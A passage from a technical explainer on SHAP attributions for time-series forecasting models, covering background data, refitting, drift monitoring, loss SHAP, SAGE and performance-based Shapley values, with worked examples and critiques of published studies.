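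Changing the reference group changes what the SHAP values explain. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compares older men with the general population and then with other older men. Only the second comparison can show what distinguishes one older man from his peers. The choice of group may make little difference when the groups overlap heavily. *Do not explain without context* (2021) explains the prediction for a loan applicant who later defaulted. Monthly income was the most important variable whether the applicant was compared with all customers or only with those who had repaid. The two explanations were similar because most customers had repaid.

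### Fixed, rolling and regime-specific backgrounds

Suppose the kiosk permanently raises its price from 160 to 190 cents while the temperature stays at 18 degrees. With a **fixed background**, price contributes −60 cones every day from then on, and the base value stays at 960.

A **rolling background** contains only recent dates, such as the previous 30 days. Price then contributes −60 on the first day, −30 on the sixteenth and 0 from the thirty-first, because by then 190 cents is the usual price. Over the same period, the base value falls from 960 to 900. The forecast is 900 throughout, but a chart of contributions alone would suggest that the effect of the price rise had worn off. When the background changes between dates s and t, the change in the base value has to be included:

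f(x(t)) − f(x(s)) = [base value(t) − base value(s)] + sum of the changes in contributions

A **regime-specific background** compares each date with others of its kind, such as recession months with other recession months. At the kiosk, the regimes could be calendar months. If July averages 27 degrees, temperature contributes only +10 on a July day at 28 degrees, instead of +100 against the annual average. The series can jump where the regime changes. If June averages 22 degrees, and both 30 June and 1 July are at 28, temperature's contribution falls overnight from +60 to +10. The base value rises by 50, which offsets the fall and leaves the forecast unchanged.

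A fixed background is usually best for a chart covering many years, since it keeps the zero point in place. A rolling background is better for showing what is new, and a regime-specific background is better for finding days that are unusual for the season. In a model with interactions, a new background can change the shape of a series, so the analyst cannot convert one version into another just by shifting it.

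The choice of reference data affects some methods more than others. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) took one test case from each of four time-series datasets and explained it with ten different background sets. KernelSHAP's explanations changed the most. Methods that group features or time steps into larger players were generally steadier, perhaps because errors within a group partly cancel. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found that using zeros or averages as the reference usually made little difference, but where the difference was substantial, averages worked better. Random samples from the training data worked slightly better still but required much more computation.

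### Averaging over different windows

With one model and one background, mean absolute SHAP for a whole sample is the weighted average of the scores in its parts. If parts 1, 2 and so on contain T(1), T(2), … of the T dates, then

I(j) = T(1)/T · I(j, part 1) + T(2)/T · I(j, part 2) + …

As with the UK inflation indicators, a long sample dilutes a short period of strong effects. A feature that scores 0.1 in 90 calm months and 2.0 in 10 crisis months averages 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.29 overall. It ranks below a feature with a steady score of 0.4, even though its score is five times as high during the crisis. If the sample started 40 months later and still included the whole crisis, the first feature would average 25/60, or about 0.42, and rank first. A ranking can therefore depend on the dataset's start date, which is often just the date an agency began collecting the data.

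A feature that ranks above another in every period also ranks above it in the whole sample, because both features' overall scores use the same period weights. If two features rank in a different order overall than in some period, their order must have changed over time. The formula also works for the signed mean and the mean square, but not for the standard deviation or the range.

### Crisis periods in China and Singapore

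Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting*, compared scores across periods for models of China's quarterly GDP growth. They used about 20 indicators, including industrial output, retail sales and freight traffic. They conclude that the importance of the variables was fairly consistent over time, except that freight had a stronger effect on the machine-learning models during the pandemic. Their tables support this for only some of the models:

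| Model | Freight's score, 2006–2023 | 2008–2010 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive benchmark | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| XGBoost, linear version | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| XGBoost, tree version | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Five other tree models | 0.05 to 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.04 |

Freight's score roughly doubled in three models and fell in the other five. In eleven further models, which first condense the indicators into a few common factors, it never exceeded 0.11.

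The tables are also inconsistent with the weighted-average formula. In the tree version of XGBoost, the floor space of new buildings scores 0.36 for 2020 to 2022. Those 12 quarters are one sixth of the 72 from 2006 to 2023, so they alone should add 0.06 to the full-sample score, but the reported score is 0.04. The figures therefore cannot all be mean absolute values from one model and one background. Refitted models, different backgrounds or a mistake in the tables could explain the discrepancy. This makes the evidence that freight mattered mainly in the pandemic weak.

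*Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025) uses a more systematic design. Attolico estimates Singapore's GDP growth in the current quarter from about seventy variables and reports their importance overall, without the COVID period, and before, during and after it. For one neural network, the thesis also includes a plot of the importance of industrial production in every quarter from 2017 to mid-2023, which shows whether a high average comes from a few quarters.

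Attolico's importance measures differ by type of model, so scores from different models are hard to compare. They include regression coefficients, the gain from splits in a tree, and integrated gradients, which add up a network's sensitivity along a path from a reference input to the actual one, but not SHAP values. Attolico also calculates confidence intervals by resampling blocks of consecutive quarters, a method that would suit SHAP scores too. A COVID period contains few quarters, so a change in rank may be no larger than the sampling error.

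A stable ranking can also mislead. *Predicting Market Troughs* (2025) calculates mean absolute SHAP values separately for July 2023 to June 2024 and for the following year. The top 20 features had similar ranks and values in both years, and the study concludes that the model's learned relationships were stable. But if the same model was used in both years, those relationships could not have changed. The comparison shows that the model used its inputs in a similar way in both years. Checking whether those inputs still predicted the market equally well requires the actual outcomes.

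### Contributions from refitted models

Forecasters usually refit their models as new data arrive. If they join the contributions from successive models into one series, a change in that series can come from the data, the model or the reference data.

Suppose the kiosk raises its price from 190 to 200 cents on the day a refit changes the model's price coefficient from −2 to −3. With the background mean still at 160, price's contribution goes from −60 to −120. The old model would have given −80 at the new price, so changing the price first attributes 20 cones of the drop to the price and 40 to the refit. Changing the model first attributes 30 to each. Shapley's rule averages the two orders, which gives 25 for the price and 35 for the refit. On each refitting date, an analyst should therefore compute contributions for the same inputs with both the old and the new model and mark the difference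 on the chart.

Refitting can reorder features even when the data haven't changed. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) trained each type of model 20 times with different random seeds and compared the rankings of 47 features for every pair of runs. The average rank correlation was 0.92 for a linear model but 0.76 to 0.79 for two kinds of tree model. Most of the trees' instability came from the many features with scores near zero. The trees' top five features were much steadier, with an average overlap of about 0.8 (1 means identical sets). For a small neural network, the top-five overlap was 0.38.

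*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found a similar pattern across 100 models of credit-card default. One variable ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, while variables in the middle of the ranking changed rank from model to model. A change from first to fifth place after a refit therefore probably deserves attention, but a change from twentieth to thirtieth may be noise.

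Correlated features make comparisons over many refits riskier. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) retrained a model 50 times on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9 between features, adding 5% noise each time. The rank correlation fell from 1.0 in the first round to 0.18 by round 31, then recovered to 0.42 by round 50. The accumulating noise makes this a harsh test, but economic indicators are often just as strongly correlated.

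Old explanations also describe retrained models less well. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested this using ExIFFI, another explanation method, instead of SHAP, on payment-fraud data in which the inputs changed over time but their relationship to fraud did not. Explanations from before the change were still relevant to the retrained model's decisions, but they were consistently less faithful than new ones, and the gap did not grow over time.

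### Collecting only out-of-sample contributions

A single model fitted to the whole sample gives a consistent series, but it explains early forecasts with knowledge of later events. To explain the forecasts that someone could actually have made, Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, use a walk-forward procedure:

1. Train the model on the data available up to date t.
2. Use it to make one forecast from the inputs at date t.
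3. Calculate the SHAP values of that forecast with that model.
4. Store them, move to the next date and repeat.

The global score is the average absolute value of the stored contributions, each of which comes from a forecast outside the model's training data. It is best to draw the background from that training data and to store the base value too, since both change with each refit. Because the procedure requires a new model for every date, Agyekum and Obese apply it to only one type of model and one forecast horizon.

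They forecast US consumer price (CPI) inflation three months ahead with a random forest, using nine predictors. One of these is inflation in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, the Federal Reserve's preferred measure. An archive of every published version of the data lets them compare two sets of inputs: the figures available at the time and today's revised figures. The table gives four of the nine mean absolute SHAP values, both from the walk-forward procedure and from a single model explained on its own training data:

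| Predictor | Real-time data, in-sample | Real-time data, out-of-sample | Revised data, in-sample | Revised data, out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current CPI inflation | 0.761 | 0.834 | 0.331 | 0.223 |
| PCE inflation | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.546 | 0.778 |
| Payroll growth | 0.655 | 0.332 | 0.600 | 0.214 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.012 | 0.072 |

The out-of-sample procedure halved the score of payroll growth on real-time data and quadrupled that of unemployment. The two procedures also cover different dates and use models trained on different amounts of data, so hindsight doesn't explain all of the change.

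Switching from real-time to revised data changes the result much more. Out of sample, PCE inflation rises from sixth place (0.039) to first (0.778), while CPI inflation falls from first to second. The forecasts were about equally accurate, with typical errors of 0.92 percentage points on real-time data and 0.90 on revised data. Agyekum and Obese conclude that the model relies on PCE inflation largely because of hindsight. In their view, the first published PCE figures are too unreliable for a real-time model to use, and the predictive value of PCE inflation appears only in the revised figures.

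### Are the revisions real?

The reported revisions are implausibly large for US data, which casts doubt on this explanation. They reach 11.1 percentage points for annual PCE inflation and 15.1 for annual GDP growth. In the example in the paper's introduction, a quarterly GDP figure changed only from −1.4% to −1.6% over three releases.

Rebasing could produce such numbers. Statistical agencies occasionally change the year in which a price index equals 100. Suppose an index stood at 120 a year ago, and rebasing changes that value to 108. After 3% inflation, the agency publishes 111.2. Dividing this by the old 120 gives inflation of −7.3% instead of the correct 3%, which looks like a revision of more than 10 points. The error disappears if both index values come from the same release.

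The direction of the revisions fits this explanation. Moving to a later base year usually lowers a price index but raises GDP measured in constant prices, so the false revisions should be positive for PCE inflation and negative for GDP growth. The reported averages are +1.4 and −1.8 points. The largest revision to CPI inflation, whose index kept the same base, is only 0.35 points.

The SHAP result may still be right. Agyekum and Obese define the real-time inputs by a single release date, which would avoid the error, but they also describe using each observation's first release, which would cause it. If the error reached the model's inputs, the forest may have made little use of PCE inflation because the calculation had corrupted it. Until someone repeats the study with growth rates calculated within each release, the twentyfold swing is weak evidence about the effect of hindsight.

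A simpler reason for caution is that CPI and PCE inflation are closely related, so a forest can switch between them with little effect on its forecasts. A modest difference in data quality might therefore change the ranking a lot. Neither version of the forest beat the forecast that inflation would stay the same, which had a typical error of 0.81 points.

### Detecting shifts in the distribution of contributions

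Comparing averages can miss changes in how a model uses its inputs. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) compare whole distributions of SHAP values instead. They calculate SHAP values for new data and for older data that the model did not train on, then train a classifier to predict from these values which set a row came from. They measure the classifier's success by the AUC, the probability that it gives a random new row a higher score than a random old one. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish the two sets. If it can, its coefficients show which features' contributions have changed.

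In one experiment, two features each kept the same distribution, but the correlation between them rose from 0 in one set of 50,000 rows to 0.2 in another. Boosted trees predicted an outcome equal to the features' product plus noise. A standard test showed no significant change in either feature (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but a highly significant change in the SHAP values of both (p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷). The SHAP values changed because each is about half the product, whose average rose from 0 to 0.2. Monitoring the predictions would also have revealed the change, since the model predicts that product.

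In another example, the SHAP values change but the distribution of predictions does not. The model is f = x1 + x2, with x1 spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x2 between 1 and 2. If the two features swap ranges and the original background is kept, the average contribution of x1 rises from 0 to 1, and that of x2 falls from 0 to −1. When the base value is fixed, however, the distribution of predictions cannot change unless the distribution of SHAP values also changes, because the base value and the SHAP values add up to the prediction.

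More recent work uses the same idea for other purposes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares SHAP values between social groups instead of between periods. If a classifier can predict people's group from their SHAP values, the model is treating the groups differently, even if their average predictions are equal. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses changes in SHAP values to find which inputs caused supply-chain forecasts to worsen.

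SHAP values can shift without the model becoming less accurate. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) emphasises this and notes that earlier studies did not test whether such shifts appear before a model fails.

Rankings are even less reliable as an alarm. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, trained tree models, distorted the test data and checked whether the mean absolute SHAP ranking changed. They either added bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise or multiplied each value by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifted it. Results for the random forest include:

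| Data | Distortion | AUC before and after | Top ten features that stayed in the top ten | Top ten positions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Gaussian noise | 94.7% → 84.6% | 9 | 9 |
| Artificial | Random factor and shift | 94.7% → 90.8% | 6 | 4 |
| Household spending | Random factor and shift | 87.0% → 86.6% | 10 | 2 |
| Communities and crime | Random factor and shift | 90.2% → 81.1% | 8 | 1 |

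Here the AUC measures how well the forest separates the two outcomes it predicts. On the artificial data, Gaussian noise lowered the AUC the most but barely changed the ranking, and the top five features stayed in the same order. On the spending data, the ranking changed a lot while the AUC hardly fell.

In a test with data on criminal reoffending, the researchers distorted people's age and race. Among people in the protected group who did not reoffend, the share the model wrongly flagged rose from 38% to 70%, while the top five SHAP features, which did not include age, stayed the same.

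Zafar and colleagues recommend combining SHAP with other monitors, including a simple decision tree fitted to imitate the model. The tree's features changed in nearly every test, but the researchers did not test how often it raises false alarms. They also compared only SHAP rankings, so a test of the full distributions might have detected some changes that the rankings missed.

For forecasts in date order, a classifier will easily distinguish January's contributions from July's, even if nothing unusual has happened. Comparing the same season in different years, with the model and background fixed, is a better test. A rolling background would gradually absorb the shift that the test is meant to find. The usual p-values are also unreliable for monthly data, because they assume independent rows.

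## Contributions to the forecast and contributions to its accuracy

A SHAP value depends on the model, its inputs and the background data, but not on the observed outcome. A feature can therefore push forecasts far in the wrong direction and still rank first by mean absolute SHAP.

Take an additive model with a base value of 0 and two independent features. On one date, A contributes +2 and B contributes −3, so the forecast is −1. The outcome turns out to be 2. The squared error depends on which contributions the forecast includes:

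| Contributions included | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 4 |
| A only | 2 | 0 |
| B only | −3 | 25 |
| Both | −1 | 9 |

Using both features raises the error from 4 to 9, so the total reduction in error is −5. Shapley's rule can divide this total between the features just as it divides a prediction. A lowers the error by 4 if it comes first and by 16 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 10. B raises the error by 21 if it comes first and by 9 if it comes second, so its share is −15. B therefore makes the forecast less accurate, although it contributes more to the forecast than A does.

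If y is the distance of the outcome from the base value, the general formula for A is

A's share = 2yA − A² − AB = A · (2y − A − B)

As in the TempShap formula, the bracket is the error of the base value plus the error of the forecast, here 2 + 3 = 5. The shares on a single date are proportional to the SHAP values, but the bracket changes from date to date, so the average shares over many dates can rank the features quite differently.

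Suppose A always moves the forecast to exactly the right value, while B is unrelated to the outcome. There are four equally common cases:

| Outcome | φ of A | φ of B | Forecast | A's share of error reduction | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | −3 | −1 | +10 | −15 |
| +2 | +2 | +3 | +5 | −2 | −3 |
| −2 | −2 | +3 | +1 | +10 | −15 |
| −2 | −2 | −3 | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| **Average** | | | | **+4** | **−9** |

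B has a higher mean absolute SHAP value than A, 3 compared with 2. On average, however, A's share reduces the squared error by 4, while B's increases it by 9. Even A has a negative share in two of the cases, where both features move the forecast in the same direction and it overshoots. Shapley's rule assigns each feature half of the extra squared error that results from combining their contributions.

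### Loss SHAP and SAGE

The shares in each row are **loss SHAP** values, which are Shapley values for the model's error on one instance rather than its prediction. A loss is a measure of error, such as the squared error.

**SAGE** (Shapley additive global importance) divides the average loss over a whole dataset. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced it in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. The value of a group of features is

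v(S) = average loss of the mean prediction − average loss of the prediction that uses only S

SAGE values add up to the total reduction in loss, and a positive value means that the feature makes the model more accurate.

For the whole dataset, v(S) is the average of the corresponding amounts for the individual instances. The Shapley values of an average of games are the averages of their Shapley values, as the weighted-sum property in the first section requires. SAGE is therefore exactly the average of the loss SHAP values:

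SAGE(j) = ( λ(j,1) + λ(j,2) + … + λ(j,T) ) / T

Here λ(j,t) is feature j's share of the error reduction on date t. In the example, A's +4 is the average of 10, −2, 10 and −2.

Mean absolute SHAP has no such additive total, because positive and negative contributions no longer cancel once their absolute values are taken. The scores of A and B sum to 5, but the forecasts are only 3 away from the base value on average.

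The two kinds of score are closely related when a model fits well. For an additive model with independent features whose contributions average zero, the formula for squared error becomes

SAGE(j) = average of φ(j,t)² + 2 · average of φ(j,t) · error(t)

where the error is the outcome minus the forecast. The first term is the squared root mean square from the section on rankings. The second is zero if the errors are unrelated to the feature's contributions, as in a linear regression on its own training data. SAGE then ranks features in the same order as the root mean square. The second term becomes negative if the feature tends to push forecasts too far. For B it is −18, which outweighs the 9 from the first term.

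Covert and colleagues estimate SAGE by sampling random instances and random orders of features together, and stop when the uncertainty is small compared with the spread of the scores. This took between a hundred and ten thousand times fewer runs of the model than explaining every instance and averaging the results.

To test the scores, they retrained models on several thousand subsets of features and checked whether subsets with a higher total score gave more accurate models. SAGE did best or nearly best on all five datasets, but it had only a small lead over the permutation test, a much simpler method that shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the error rises. The correlation between total score and accuracy was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for the permutation test on bank marketing data, and about 0.49 for both on images of handwritten digits. The comparison did not include mean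 absolute SHAP, so the argument for preferring SAGE to it is based on what the two scores measure.

Covert and colleagues also used SAGE to find corrupted inputs. When they added one to every month number in the bank data, the month feature's SAGE value fell well below its value in clean data. Converting the length of phone calls from minutes to seconds or hours visibly changed that feature's SAGE value.

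The same approach can rank lags. *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (2026) treats each lag of a series as a player and measures how much the lags reduce the mean squared error, compared with always forecasting the training mean.

### Leaving a feature out or scrambling it

The loss SHAP values that Lundberg and colleagues used in 2019 have the opposite sign, so a negative value means that a feature helps.

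Their calculation also treats absent features differently. SAGE first averages the model's predictions over the possible values of an absent feature, then calculates the loss of that average prediction. Lundberg and colleagues calculate the loss separately for each background row, then average the losses. (Their fast algorithm for trees is also an approximation, because the loss is not a simple sum of the trees' outputs.)

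The order of these two steps can change the conclusion. With the four cases above as background data, averaging the losses gives average error reductions of 8 for A and 0 for B, instead of 4 and −9. For squared error in an additive model with independent features, the difference always equals the variance of the feature's contributions in the background data, which is 4 for A and 9 for B.

SAGE compares the forecast with one that ignores B, which would be more accurate. Averaging the loss SHAP values compares it with a forecast that uses B's value from a random date. Since B is pure noise, a random value adds as much error as the real one, so B appears harmless. An average of loss SHAP values therefore equals SAGE only if both handle absent features the same way.

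SAGE's own definition fills in absent features as conditional SHAP does, but in practice the algorithm of Covert and colleagues fills them in independently.

### Monitoring a hospital model

Lundberg and colleagues gave an early demonstration of loss SHAP in the hospital experiment mentioned in the section on time series. The data covered 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals from June 2012 to May 2016, with 2,185 features. The researchers trained boosted trees on the first year of data to predict how long each patient would spend in the operating room, then ran the model on the next three years to simulate its use in practice.

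Their **monitoring plots** show the loss SHAP values of one feature in date order. For comparison, they also plotted the model's overall squared error, averaged over the nearest 1,000 procedures. The error rose when the training year ended, as expected, and then had short spikes that were hard to distinguish from chance.

The swapped room labels were clear in the plot for room 6 but did not show in the overall error, because few procedures took place in the two rooms. Monitoring the inputs could also miss such a fault, because swapping the labels of two equally busy rooms does not change how often each label occurs. For the same reason, such a swap would probably have little effect on the mean absolute SHAP values of the room features.

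The configuration problem, which nobody had noticed before, appeared in the plot for general anaesthesia. Soon after the simulated deployment began, this feature suddenly increased the error, because a broken link had left the type of anaesthesia blank in some records at one hospital.

The third problem developed slowly. One feature marked patients who were having an ablation, a procedure that treats atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) by creating small scars in the heart. The feature reduced the error at first, but became less useful, and by the end it made the predictions worse. The researchers asked the hospital about possible causes and learned that it had started using a balloon catheter that freezes the tissue, which is quicker than burning it point by point. Better burning catheters and specialised staff had also shortened the procedure, but the model's predictions were still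 based on the old durations.

This decline would be hard to see in ordinary SHAP values. The model was fixed and only the outcome had changed, so an ablation would still have added about as much time to the prediction at the end as at the beginning.

The researchers compared ablations among the first 30,000 procedures of the test period with those among the last 60,000 and found a highly significant difference in the feature's effect on the error (p = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹). They chose to test this feature after seeing its plot, and with 2,185 features, some plots may look unusual by chance. A p-value this small would remain significant after correction for 2,185 tests, but a weaker trend might not. The researchers do not report how often the plots led to false alarms.

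Loss SHAP values can also show where a feature is useful. Plotted against the time of day, they showed that the start time reduced the error most just after 7:30 and 8:30 a.m., when the hospitals scheduled long planned operations.

### Dividing the error of a series of forecasts

When forecasters refit their models, the errors they want to explain come from many models. Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues developed the **performance-based Shapley value** (PBSV) for this situation in *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*, a 2022 working paper revised in 2024. The PBSV divides the loss of a whole series of out-of-sample forecasts among the predictors.

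The players are again the predictors. For each group of predictors, the method calculates what every model in the series would have forecast with only that group available, and then the loss of those forecasts over the evaluation period. The PBSVs and the loss of the base forecasts add up exactly to the actual loss. A negative PBSV means that the predictor reduces the loss. If the analyst instead divides a measure for which higher is better, such as R², a positive value means that the predictor improves performance.

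Mean squared error can be divided among the features for each forecast and then averaged over forecasts, as in SAGE. This does not work for the root mean squared error (RMSE), because the average of the roots does not equal the root of the average, so its PBSVs have to be computed from the RMSE of the whole period.

The documentation of the researchers' software on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, includes an artificial example. The outcome is the sum of three independent predictors plus noise, so all three are equally useful by construction. A linear regression and a random forest each make 400 forecasts, with a refit before each one, and the final forecast is the average of the two:

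| Predictor | Mean absolute SHAP, all 400 forecasts | Contribution to RMSE, all 400 forecasts | Contribution to RMSE, first ten forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 0.86 | −0.40 | −0.17 |
| x1 | 0.79 | −0.37 | −0.28 |
| x2 | 0.77 | −0.35 | +0.21 |
| Base forecasts | | 2.11 | 1.40 |
| **RMSE** | | **0.99** | **1.17** |

Over the whole period, every predictor reduces the error. But in the first ten forecasts, x2 increases it, although x2 is just as useful as the others. A short run of harmful contributions is therefore weak evidence against a predictor.

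Borup and colleagues also propose an importance measure for refitted models, the **time-series Shapley importance** (TS-Shapley-VI). It measures how much each predictor matters for the in-sample predictions of all the models that produced the forecasts, instead of only the last one. Comparing it with the PBSV shows whether the predictors that mattered most in-sample also made the forecasts more accurate.

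Their **model accordance score** compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the predictors that mattered most in training also reduced the out-of-sample loss most, in the same order. In the artificial example, the documentation reports a score of 1 and a p-value of about 0.021, using mean absolute SHAP for the forecasts as the importance measure. That is about 1 in 48, which is the chance of a perfect match if the order of three predictors and the sign of each effect are random. (The example code passes the ten-forecast results to the score, but these cannot match perfectly, since x2 increased the error. The reported score fits the results for all 400 forecasts.)

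The accordance score depends on ranks and signs, not on the size of the errors, so a high score alone does not mean that a model is good. The documentation recommends reading it alongside a measure such as the RMSE. A model with a low RMSE and a low accordance score forecast well, but not because of the predictors it had learned to rely on most.

### Why important predictors fail to help

When Borup and colleagues applied these measures to forecasts of US inflation, they found important discrepancies between the predictors' importance in the training data and their PBSVs. They used simulations to analyse three possible causes: overfitting, structural breaks and changes in the volatility of the predictors.

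A linear model makes it easy to see how each cause works. Suppose the model has learned a coefficient w for a predictor, its true coefficient in the forecast period is β, and its standard deviation in that period is s. If the predictor is independent of everything else in the model and its average has not changed, it reduces the mean squared error by

w · (2β − w) · s²

In the following cases, the model has learned w = 1 from training data in which the predictor's standard deviation was 1:

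| Case | True coefficient later | Standard deviation later | Root mean square SHAP in training | Root mean square SHAP later | Reduction in mean squared error later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Overfitting | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Structural break | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Higher volatility | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | +4 |

With overfitting, the model has fitted noise as if it were a relationship, so every contribution based on it adds error to a new forecast. In a structural break, the relationship itself changes. A predictor that still has some effect can then increase the error if its true coefficient falls below half the learned one, because the forecasts overshoot by more than they would miss without the predictor. Something similar probably happened with the ablation feature, with the procedure still taking time but much less than the model had learned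 to add to its forecasts.

Changes in volatility alter the ranking even if the model is exactly right. When a predictor's standard deviation doubles, its contributions double and its benefit quadruples. A predictor that hardly moved in the training data, and so had low importance there, can therefore become the most valuable one later.

In the first three cases, the contributions are the same size in training and afterwards, so calculating SHAP values out of sample does not show whether a predictor helps. Agyekum and Obese argue for their walk-forward procedure partly on the grounds that a model can learn noise specific to its training sample. The procedure keeps later data out of the explanation, but a model that has learned noise also applies it to new inputs, and the resulting contributions can be just as large. Distinguishing these cases requires a comparison with the outcomes.

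### Groups whose effect on accuracy changes sign

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) found that the same kind of information can make forecasts of British inflation less accurate in one period and more accurate in the next. The study used the individual shop prices that statisticians collect for the consumer price index. For each month and each of 11 spending categories, it summarised the distribution of price changes with measures such as the share of prices that stayed the same and the deciles of the nonzero changes. Boosted trees used these summaries to forecast inflation 1 to 24 months ahead.

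An algorithm then combined this forecast with two others, one from macroeconomic indicators and one from past inflation alone, giving more weight to those that had recently performed better. To find out which price data improved the combination, the economists sorted them into five groups and retrained the trees for every possible selection of groups. The amount to divide was the percentage by which the price data reduced the mean absolute error of the other two forecasts combined, so positive values mean that a group helps:

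| Group | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unchanged prices | +0.09 | −0.12 |
| Mean and middle three deciles of price changes | −0.78 | +0.68 |
| Top three deciles | −0.20 | +0.77 |
| Bottom three deciles | +0.26 | +0.53 |
| Calendar month | +0.24 | +1.04 |
| **Total** | **−0.40** | **+2.91** |

Three of the five groups change sign. For the share of unchanged prices, both values are close to zero, so the change means little. The clearest reversal is in the middle of the distribution, which did the most harm before 2020 and clearly helped afterwards. An average over both periods would be close to zero and would make this group look irrelevant. The calendar month gets the largest share after 2020 even though the other forecasts already account for the seasons. Its benefit comes from combining the time of year with the price data.

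The table shows averages over 24 horizons, but the effects also change sign between horizons. From 2020, the bottom deciles improved forecasts most at 11 to 14 months ahead but worsened them beyond about 16 months. Before 2020, they improved forecasts at short and medium horizons but increased the error by more than 3% at 24 months.

The totals are small partly because the algorithm gives a poor forecast less weight, which limits how much it can reduce accuracy. The price-data forecast on its own was worse than the one from past inflation at every horizon before 2020, by up to 44%. After 2020 it was better at 23 of the 24 horizons, by up to 39%. Adding it to the combination improved accuracy significantly after 2020 (p = 0.001) but not before (p = 0.55). The study gives no margins of error for the individual groups, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

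Retraining also makes these values differ from SAGE values and PBSVs, which describe how existing models use their inputs. A retrained model can partly replace a missing group with information from the other groups, so the values of Chen and colleagues measure how much useful information each group adds rather than how heavily a particular model depends on it.

Similar reversals occur in finance. In *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance*, Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues (2025) forecast the returns of US shares from 207 company characteristics, then bought the shares with the highest forecasts and bet against those with the lowest. From 1973 to 2021, this portfolio had a Sharpe ratio (its average excess return divided by the volatility of its returns) of 1.80, compared with 0.47 for the market.

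They divided the difference of 1.33 among 20 groups of characteristics, with positive values for groups that improved performance. Four groups accounted for 0.86 of it: risk, earnings, momentum and seasonal momentum. Risk and momentum generally helped until 2002 but often hurt afterwards, while earnings and seasonal momentum helped consistently. The "loss" that this method divides can be any measure of performance that the forecasts determine. Here it depends on how investors use the forecasts and is not a forecast error.

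### Waiting for the outcome

All of these measures require the actual outcome. An analyst can calculate ordinary SHAP values as soon as the model makes a forecast, but has to wait to find out whether each contribution helped. The wait is a few hours for a forecast of how long an operation will take, but for an inflation forecast made in January 2024 for 24 months ahead, it lasts until the January 2026 figure comes out. A chart of loss SHAP values for such inflation forecasts always ends two years before the present, and the analyst may have replaced the model with a refitted one before the outcome is known.

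Outcome data can also be revised after publication. A feature that reduced the error measured against the first estimate of GDP growth may have increased the error measured against a later one, so the analyst has to decide in advance which release to use.

Tests for shifts in the distribution of SHAP values can give an earlier warning because they do not need outcomes. But they would probably have missed the problem with the ablation feature, where only the outcome changed.

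## Whether a feature with a low score can be dropped

Analysts often use a global ranking to shorten a model's list of inputs. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to rank the features by a summary such as mean absolute SHAP and keep those above a chosen threshold. Even a feature with a score of exactly zero may not be safe to drop, because a model's output can depend on a feature whose SHAP value is zero on every date.

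### A score of zero from a model that uses the feature

Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 and have always been equal. The data then contain only (0,0) and (1,1), which occur equally often. The model gives these outputs:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 0 | 5 |
| x1 = 1 | 4 | 1 |

The base value is 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. To explain (1,1), interventional SHAP also runs the model on (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur. Adding feature 1 first raises the output by 2, from 0.5 to 2.5, the average for (1,0) and (1,1). Adding it after feature 2 lowers the output by 2, from 3, the average for (0,1) and (1,1), to 1. The average over both orders is 0. The same happens at (0,0), so feature 1 has a global score of 0.

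Now suppose the two series part and (1,0) occurs for the first time. With the same background, the contributions are:

| Inputs | Prediction | φ of feature 1 | φ of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| (1,0) | 4 | +2 | +1.5 |

A chart of feature 1's contributions would be flat at zero for years and then jump above feature 2's. Feature 1 is redundant as long as the two move together, because a model that returned x2 would make the same predictions. But at (1,0), that simpler model would return 0, while the original returns 4.

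### A feature that matters within the data

In this example, an analyst could still drop feature 1 without changing any past prediction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a worse case, in which the output depends on the feature within the data itself.

The data lie on a ring in the plane. Points on the left and right of the ring can have the same x2 but different outputs, so no function of x2 alone could reproduce the model. Yet the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero everywhere on the ring, because the model's outputs off the ring, where there are no data, offset feature 1's effect on the ring.

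They found this example with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. This works because SHAP values are weighted sums of the model's outputs. They divided the plane into a grid, required feature 1's SHAP value to be zero in every cell with data, and maximised the difference in output between two cells with the same x2. One of their smaller examples has nine cells, four of them with data.

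A formula can do the same on a grid of that size. Take f = x1 · (1 − 4·x2²), and let the data consist of (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), equally often. At all four points, the output is simply x1. The base value is 0. At (1,0), the contributions are as follows:

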